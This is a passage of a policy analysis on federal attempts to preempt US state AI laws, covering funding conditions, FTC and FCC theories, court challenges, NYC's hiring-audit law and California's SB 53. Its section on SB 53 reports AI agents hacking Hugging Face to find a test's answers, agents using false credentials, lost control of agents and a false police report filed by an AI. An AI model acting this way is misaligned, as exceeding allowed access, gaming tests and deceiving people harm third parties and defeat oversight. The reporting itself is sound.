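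The president may not have much power to attach AI conditions to broadband money. Congress can attach conditions to federal money, as it did when it withheld some highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. When the Supreme Court upheld that condition in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it required conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. Congress attached no condition about AI to the broadband program, and it divided the money among the states by formula. To connect the two, the order claims that a fragmented set of AI laws threatens broadband construction. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, since a law about what AI companies disclose has no obvious effect on laying cable.

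In a similar case, the Transportation Department tried to make grant recipients help enforce immigration law, and a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled the condition unlawful in November 2025. The judge found that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions.

States would have a harder time challenging the withholding of broadband money. The 2021 statute exempts the NTIA's decisions on the program from the general law against arbitrary agency action. In suits under the statute, courts can overturn a decision essentially only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state would have to persuade a judge that withholding money over AI laws falls outside the statute altogether. Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument, but only in narrow circumstances. Bullock thinks states would have at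 least a decent chance. That seems fair, but a state could wait years for its money while it litigated.

No state has had to bring that case, because the NTIA keeps putting off the decision. On 6 March 2026 it postponed the notice so it could review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it decided to spend some of the $21 billion on homes and businesses that still had no service. An agency spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast that guidance on everything else would wait until the NTIA knew the cost of that round (*More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). The round could take 277 days, until about June 2027. One estimate puts its cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, between a quarter and almost half of the money the administration is using as leverage over the states.

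The guidance must eventually identify the states that lose money over AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, led a letter on 30 September asking the department to release the guidance.

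In the meantime the threat may deter legislators without the government having to defend it in court. It should work best on small rural states that need the money, while California and New York can afford to lose it. Bullock took this point from two conservative commentators writing about the 2025 moratorium. Three of the largest states, New York, Illinois and California, went on to enact AI laws in 2026, which fits this argument. The evidence for other states is thin. Levy reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, although the number enacting AI laws had fallen by July.

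The order's less publicized instruction on grants could matter more. Every federal agency must review its discretionary grants, those it chooses how to award, and consider making states promise not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants. Most of the statutes behind those grants have nothing to do with AI, and states could raise the same objections that worked against the Transportation Department. But some statutes give an agency so much freedom that it could deny a state a grant for almost any reason. The order sets no deadline for this review.

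### The FCC

The order directs the FCC to consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the obvious targets. An agency's regulations can displace state law only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The FCC's power covers communications by wire and radio, and the agency has never claimed significant authority over how companies build AI.

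Even Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of overriding state AI laws, called the attempt a "Quixotic exercise in futility" after studying the FCC's powers, according to Bullock. Judges have also become less willing to let agencies find new powers in old statutes. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

### The FTC's theory of deception

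The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The order directed the agency to explain when that ban preempts state laws requiring AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC published a proposal on 1 July 2026, by a vote of 2 to 0, and took comments until the end of July.

Most of the proposal concerns companies rather than states. The FTC says a company deceives its customers if it steers an AI system toward ideological aims that it has not disclosed and that customers would not expect, and that complying with a state law is no excuse. It says Colorado's act appears to coerce companies into doing this, and describes such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

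Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants by predicted sales ability, and it advances 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women. The vendor finds that the software lowers scores for career gaps. It removes that factor, and the software now advances 27 percent of women. If the vendor did this because of Colorado's law and told nobody, the FTC might call the new ranking deceptive. That argument would have two problems.

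The change may have made the software more accurate. If people with career gaps sell as well as everyone else, the old ranking was misleading. The National Consumer Law Center makes this objection on behalf of its low-income clients in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, which calls it false to treat any correction of bias as a loss of accuracy. As Bullock points out, Colorado's act also prohibited only "unlawful" discrimination, so it could require an untruthful output only if another valid law already did.

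If the change did make the ranking less accurate, the vendor could tell its customers. According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may be able to avert deception with truthful statements about its model's aims. A vendor that made such a statement could obey both Colorado and the FTC, so the FTC would have little basis for claiming impossibility preemption. It would have to argue instead that state discrimination laws obstruct the purpose of a 1938 ban on deceiving customers. Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used that ban to displace a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

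Tech Policy Press's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) concludes that the FTC did not meaningfully argue for preemption, though it set out a fairly aggressive theory for policing AI companies. The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists the scope of preemption among the open questions. The statement might do little to help companies escape state law, and it might expose them to a new federal risk.

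The document is also weak because it is a policy statement, normally the least binding kind of agency guidance. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes this and finds it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) may explain the request. In that case, the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim that its drug labels preempted injury suits, partly because the agency had announced this without letting states and others comment. The FTC has avoided that mistake, but a judge would still owe its opinion on preemption little deference.

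Civil rights and digital rights groups want the proposal withdrawn. *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, has the support of eight other organizations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its allies, in a comment published by EFF (2026), argue that the FTC cannot preempt laws that Congress has left alone, and that the proposal violates the First Amendment because the government would judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. This second argument is awkward for the administration, which itself makes a First Amendment argument against state laws.

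The FTC's proposal also targeted Colorado's 2024 act, which the state had already repealed in May, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The proposal could still affect other states' discrimination laws, such as Illinois's.

### Three constitutional arguments

The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force does not need new powers from Congress to argue that a state law violates the Constitution. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up in January, and it had filed no suits by early March, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The order suggests the task force could also argue that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws, but there are few such regulations. Bullock adds that a company facing real costs from a legally vulnerable state law could sue on its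 own.

#### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer that states may not unduly interfere with that commerce even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that it invalidates some state AI laws, and the executive order makes the same claim.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) is the main obstacle to this argument. The majority held that a state law is generally safe unless it purposely favors the state's own businesses over outsiders. The frontier laws treat developers the same wherever they are based, and the burden of California's law falls most heavily on Californian companies. Supporters of the argument therefore prefer the older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which even an evenhanded law is invalid if its burden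 on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case the Court struck down an Arizona order that would have made a grower pack its cantaloupes inside the state.

*Ross* left that test in place, and four justices would have let the pork producers continue their case, so the argument isn't hopeless. But New York's law is meant to protect against mass casualties, a more serious benefit than the better reputation for its melons that Arizona claimed. A judge would have to decide that the RAISE Act does almost nothing for safety, though the legislature that passed it thought otherwise. Bullock thinks that unlikely, and so do some conservatives. The Daily Signal's *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* quotes the warning in *Ross* that the doctrine is not a "roving license" for judges to decide what states may regulate.

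#### Compelled speech

Disclosure laws face a more serious challenge, because *Zauderer* gives states leeway to require disclosure of facts but not opinions. California has lost two cases on that distinction in its federal appeals court. In August 2024 the court upheld an order blocking a rule that made online businesses report on whether their products might expose children to harmful content. In September it sided with the social network X against a law that made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation.

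A frontier framework resembles those reports in that a developer has to describe how it judges a danger. But the danger is a weapon or a cyberattack rather than other people's lawful speech, so the state isn't pressing anyone to remove opinions it dislikes. Most of the framework is also a factual description of what the company does. SB 53 would therefore probably survive a challenge, though its requirement to summarize assessments of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable than the rest.

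xAI challenged California's training-data law, AB 2013, in court in December 2025, just before the law took effect. It argued that the required summary of its datasets would take its trade secrets without compensation and compel it to speak, and that the law was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown that it would have to reveal trade secrets or that the law violated its right to free speech.

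The ruling is preliminary and does not bind other courts, but it shows a problem for any company making these claims together, because the vaguer AB 2013's duty is, the easier it is to meet without revealing a secret.

#### Equal protection

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws", and courts are highly skeptical of laws that treat people differently by race. xAI and the Justice Department used this clause against Colorado. They argue that a company liable for unequal results will adjust its software by race and sex to avoid them, so the state is pushing it to discriminate. Colorado's act also exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, which let them argue that the state favored one kind of unequal treatment over another.

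In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court came close to the question of whether rules against disparate impact are consistent with equal protection. It ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better on it than Black ones. The Court decided the case under Title VII, but Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that it would one day have to decide the constitutional question.

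If courts accepted the argument, it would endanger both Illinois's ban on AI with a discriminatory effect and the general disparate impact rule in Title VII, which the Supreme Court has applied since 1971. It would not affect the frontier laws, which do not deal with discrimination. No court decided the point in Colorado because the state gave up the law first.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first broad state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and keep extensive records of how they did so. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with reservations in May 2024 and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February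 2026.

Colorado legislators tried to rewrite the state's AI act in the spring of 2025 and again in a special session that August. They could not agree either time, so in August they postponed the date it takes effect to 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis disliked the act enough to support Congress in overriding state AI laws generally. In March 2026 a working group he had convened proposed replacing the act with a narrower one.

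xAI sued on 9 April 2026, in a case known as *xAI v. Weiser* after the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser. Besides equal protection, it claimed that the act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce and was too vague. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join a private equal protection case over race or sex, which gave the task force a way into court without bringing its own suit. On the same day Weiser agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it. On 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and put a law based mainly on notice in its place.

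Jung counts this as the task force's first win, though no court ruled on the merits because the state consented to the pause before it had to defend the act.

Colorado would probably have narrowed its act even without the lawsuit, though probably at a different time and possibly by less. By April 2026 the governor had opposed the act for nearly two years, the legislature had delayed it once, and a replacement had been drafted. But legislators had failed to agree twice before. If they failed again, the old act would take effect on 30 June, so its supporters could hold out for stronger duties in the replacement. The freeze took away much of that leverage a few weeks before the session ended.

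Other states would be harder to sway this way. Colorado's governor wanted the law gone, and its attorney general was willing to pause it within two weeks. In California, the attorney general's office opposed xAI's request to block AB 2013, and the law remained in force. The governors of New York and Illinois signed their frontier laws after the executive order. Jung, who wants preemption, doubts that lawsuits can achieve it, because the department can challenge only one law at a time and has to prove each one unconstitutional. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) found no likely legal basis for broad preemption.

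## Whether the state laws work, and what differing rules cost

There is no good evidence yet that a state or city AI law has made hiring fairer or models safer. Most of the laws are less than a year old, and several have not taken effect. The best studied is New York City's Local Law 144, which has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Research on that law has mostly examined whether employers publish the required documents, and offers very little evidence on whether they discriminate less.

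### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites in the fall of 2023 for the audits and notices that Local Law 144 requires. They searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and the researchers then checked the students' findings.

| Employers | Number | With a bias audit | With a notice to applicants |
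|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring in New York City at the time | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not hiring there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. These figures don't show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit online may not use hiring software, may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or may be ignoring the law. It may also have emailed its notices to applicants, which the law allows and the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

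The main cause seems to be that employers conclude the law does not apply to them. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said so. Each employer decides this for itself, so two companies can rent the same program from the same vendor and only one may owe an audit. Nobody outside the company has a formal way to challenge its decision, and the city keeps no central register of audits.

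One employer replied that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City. So the law changed how at least one company hires, though nobody knows whether its applicants were better off.

The sample came largely from employers that recruit Cornell students, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also searched about four months after enforcement began, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

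### Why the published audits look so good

The audits that employers did publish were nearly all favorable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below the four-fifths (0.8) benchmark. Taken at face value, that would mean hiring software rarely disadvantages any group by much.

Auditors interviewed for a companion study gave a different account. They said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the benchmark, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that had removed its audit from the web before the students began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

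An employer has good reason to hide a bad result. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 for a year of violations, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.67 gives rejected applicants evidence for such a suit and gets no legal protection in return, so its lawyers might sensibly advise it to risk the fine.

Employers also left out about a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups, because the city's rules let auditors skip very small groups. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) say that including demographic groups and getting reliable data were among the challenges of building software to run the law's tests. They work for Eticas, a firm that sells audits, so they have an interest in more demanding rules, but the missing ratios support their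 point about demographic groups.

Nor did the published audits help applicants much. None explained its figures well enough for someone to decide whether to apply.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, received only two complaints in that time. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software did not reach the right place.

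The agency had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential noncompliance. Several of these may be at one company, and they are only "potential" because the auditors faced the same difficulty as the students. Even so, differences of judgment can't explain so large a gap. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

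Two complaints in two years offer little reassurance, because applicants often don't know when software has screened them. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. Enforcement that relies on complaints therefore works worst against employers that don't disclose their use of the software.

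The agency agreed to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the enforcement gaps in its advice to employers. Better complaint handling and more careful reviews should catch some employers that are clearly covered, but they won't fix the definition of a covered tool.

New York's layoff form also relies on employers to classify themselves, and by May 2026 none had ticked its box for technology. The draft notice rules that Illinois withdrew would have been harder to avoid, because they covered any software that influenced a decision.

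### The first year of SB 53

Several large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic published a new one written for the law in December 2025. The law therefore did little to bring these frameworks about. It mainly turned voluntary promises into duties that the attorney general can enforce.

The first dispute over such a promise came within six weeks. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety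 law*.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model did not have it. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes for one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

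The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and California has announced no penalty under SB 53 since. Even if the Midas Project was right, the state would have a hard case, because the company wrote the promise and can offer its own interpretation. SB 53 also seems to let a developer relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later, because developers have 30 days to publish changes to their frameworks.

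#### An attack that the state did not count

According to the state's later complaint, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents got into five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). It probably fell short because nobody was hurt. This is the clearest failure of the law so far, since an AI system escaping its developer's control is one of the dangers the law was meant to address. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said it was a mistake to replace the earlier bill with the narrower one. SB 1047 might have done more, but nobody can say whether its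 safety protocols would have contained these agents.

The public learned of the attack because OpenAI announced it. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November the Governor of California announced the state's next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how the state is carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices to affect AI governance around the world.

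The incident reports cannot yet show whether the law is useful, because the state's first anonymized totals are not due until January 2027. Developers' summaries of the risks from internal use are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's summaries had included any warning.

### California's suit rests on older law

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's business and the OpenAI foundation over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit appears to make no claim under SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) and *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), which summarizes the complaint, both list claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules, which date from 1872.

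The state accuses OpenAI of three kinds of unfair competition:

- It misled the public about the safety of its models and tests, and its agents used stolen or false credentials to get into other companies' systems.
- It developed very capable models without safeguards to match the risk.
- It created a public nuisance by endangering people and businesses with devices connected to the internet.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, voluntary disclosure revealed about a third of the incidents, and SB 53 did not reveal the rest. The state got the larger number through an investigation, and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta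 Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state still accuses the company of stonewalling by answering with blog posts and redacted emails.

OpenAI has not accepted the accusations. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that the company had produced since July.

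#### What the older law could cost OpenAI

The Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, against $1 million under SB 53. It looks like the weaker weapon, but the total depends on what a court counts:

- If each of 80 incidents is one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum is 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000.
- If each Californian whom the company misled is a violation, one million users would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

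Courts have accepted large counts of violations before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, based on the number of misleading communications. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a court to order changes to how the company works. That order could matter more than the money, since SB 53 itself cannot make a developer test its models more safely than the developer's own framework promises.

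Other plaintiffs are also using older law. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, and Texas and Florida, which have no frontier law, have brought their own cases. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund and others, 2026) relies on the same California statute and cites other incidents, including a false report that an AI model submitted to the Philadelphia police.

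Both sides of the preemption debate can cite these cases. Opponents of special AI laws can argue that ordinary consumer protection law applied to the worst incident of the year when SB 53 did not. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a judge will have to decide what counts as safe testing without a statute that defines it. Defenders of the frontier laws can fairly reply that states need better frontier laws for these reasons.

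### What California expected its rules to cost

The best official figures on cost come from the California Privacy Protection Agency. It first estimated that its package of rules on automated decisions, cybersecurity audits and risk assessments would cost about 52,000 businesses a total of $3.5 billion in the first year, or an average of about $67,000 each. The agency narrowed the rules in the spring of 2025, after industry objected.

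| First-year cost to businesses | Original proposal | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole package | $3.5 billion | About $1.2 billion |
| Automated decision rules alone | $834 million | $143 million |

CalMatters reported at the time that the agency's staff expected 90 percent of the businesses originally covered by the rules to drop out. That figure suggests the saving came from covering fewer businesses, not from lowering the cost for each one. Suppose the original rules had covered 100 businesses at an average cost of $10,000, for a total of $1 million. If the narrower rules cover 10 of them and the total falls by 83 percent, as the agency's figure did, the new total is about $170,000. Each remaining business then pays an average of about $17,000, up from $10,000.

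So the saving came from covering fewer businesses, not from cheaper duties for the rest. The lightest users of the software probably dropped out first. The most important change was to the definition of a covered tool. An earlier draft included software that substantially helped a person make a decision, but the final rules leave such software out.

The final definition is close to the one that weakened Local Law 144. Employers can avoid most of the cost by having a qualified person review the software's output, and the state gives up most of the notices and appeals it had planned. Workers may be better off with this review than with a notice if the review is real, but if it is a formality, the rules cost little because they do very little. The actual cost is still unknown because the agency's estimates are forecasts and employers already using these tools have until January 2027 to comply.

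### The trillion-dollar estimate

California's figures cover the cost of one state's rules, but critics of state AI laws worry more about the cost of many different ones. The estimate that best fits their argument is about privacy laws. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022) calculated that fifty state privacy laws would cost businesses outside each state between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. Small businesses would pay $20 billion to $23 billion of the annual total. The report came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

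The estimate assumes that every state passes a privacy law, though only twenty have. Nearly a third of the total comes from California's law, which was already in force when the report came out. ITIF expected that law to cost $78 billion a year, $46 billion within the state and $32 billion elsewhere.

An earlier ITIF study, *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law* (McQuinn and Castro 2019), estimated that a single national law modeled on Europe's and California's would cost $122 billion a year, while a lighter one would cost about $6 billion. That twentyfold difference suggests that the strictness of the rules affects costs far more than the number of versions does. The 2019 and 2022 totals cover different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

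ITIF attributed about $71 billion of the $122 billion to companies having less access to data and $33 billion to less effective advertising. Together these effects make up 85 percent of the total, so most of it was not paperwork either. AI transparency laws have neither effect, since a developer that publishes a safety framework keeps all of its data and an employer that tells applicants about its software loses no advertising revenue. The privacy estimate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the AI laws in this dispute, even if it is accurate for privacy laws.

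### The cost of differing rules

Complying with a law's duties and adapting to differences between state laws are separate costs. In an invented example, a developer spends $2 million to comply with the first state's frontier law and $100,000 to adapt the documents for each of two others, or $2.2 million in total. If Congress replaced the three laws with an equally strict federal one, the developer would save $200,000. If Congress replaced them with a weak federal law that cost $500,000 to follow, the developer would save $1.7 million, of which $1.5 million would come from the weaker duties. A company that complains about a patchwork of state laws may have either saving in mind.

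Adapting to the different frontier laws probably costs little, because their texts are so similar. Illinois's annual audit is an additional expense, but a developer would pay for one under the FRONTIER Act too. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, even $5 million a year in compliance costs would be 1 percent of revenue.

Hiring software is a harder case. California's privacy rules exempt most small firms, but Illinois's notice rule applies to an employer with a single worker. New York City, Illinois and California also define a covered tool differently, so an employer in all three has to check the same program against each definition, and a small one may have to pay a lawyer to do it. California's training-data law also has no revenue threshold, though a small developer can comply with one document. These costs are real, but critics usually describe them by counting laws or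 bills, which doesn't measure what any company spends.

### Claims without measurements

No measurements support several of the strongest claims in this debate. Supporters of state laws argue that publishing a safety framework makes a developer more careful. That is plausible, but nobody has compared developers' conduct before and after SB 53 in a way that separates the law's effect from that of public pressure. Supporters also hope that notices will help applicants avoid biased software, but the Cornell students had trouble even finding the notices.

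Critics argue that state laws drive away startups, discourage investment and help China catch up. Existing state laws on frontier AI do not delay model releases, so any effect on the race with China would have to come from lost money or staff time, which nobody has estimated. The claim that companies will leave a state because of its AI laws is no better supported.

William Collins could estimate the effects of state fair employment laws because the census had recorded workers' incomes. A similar study of hiring software would need data on which employers use it, and no public dataset records that. New York City could have built such a dataset from the bias audits it requires, but it left employers to post them on their own websites. Trained students given half an hour to search for the audits usually found none.
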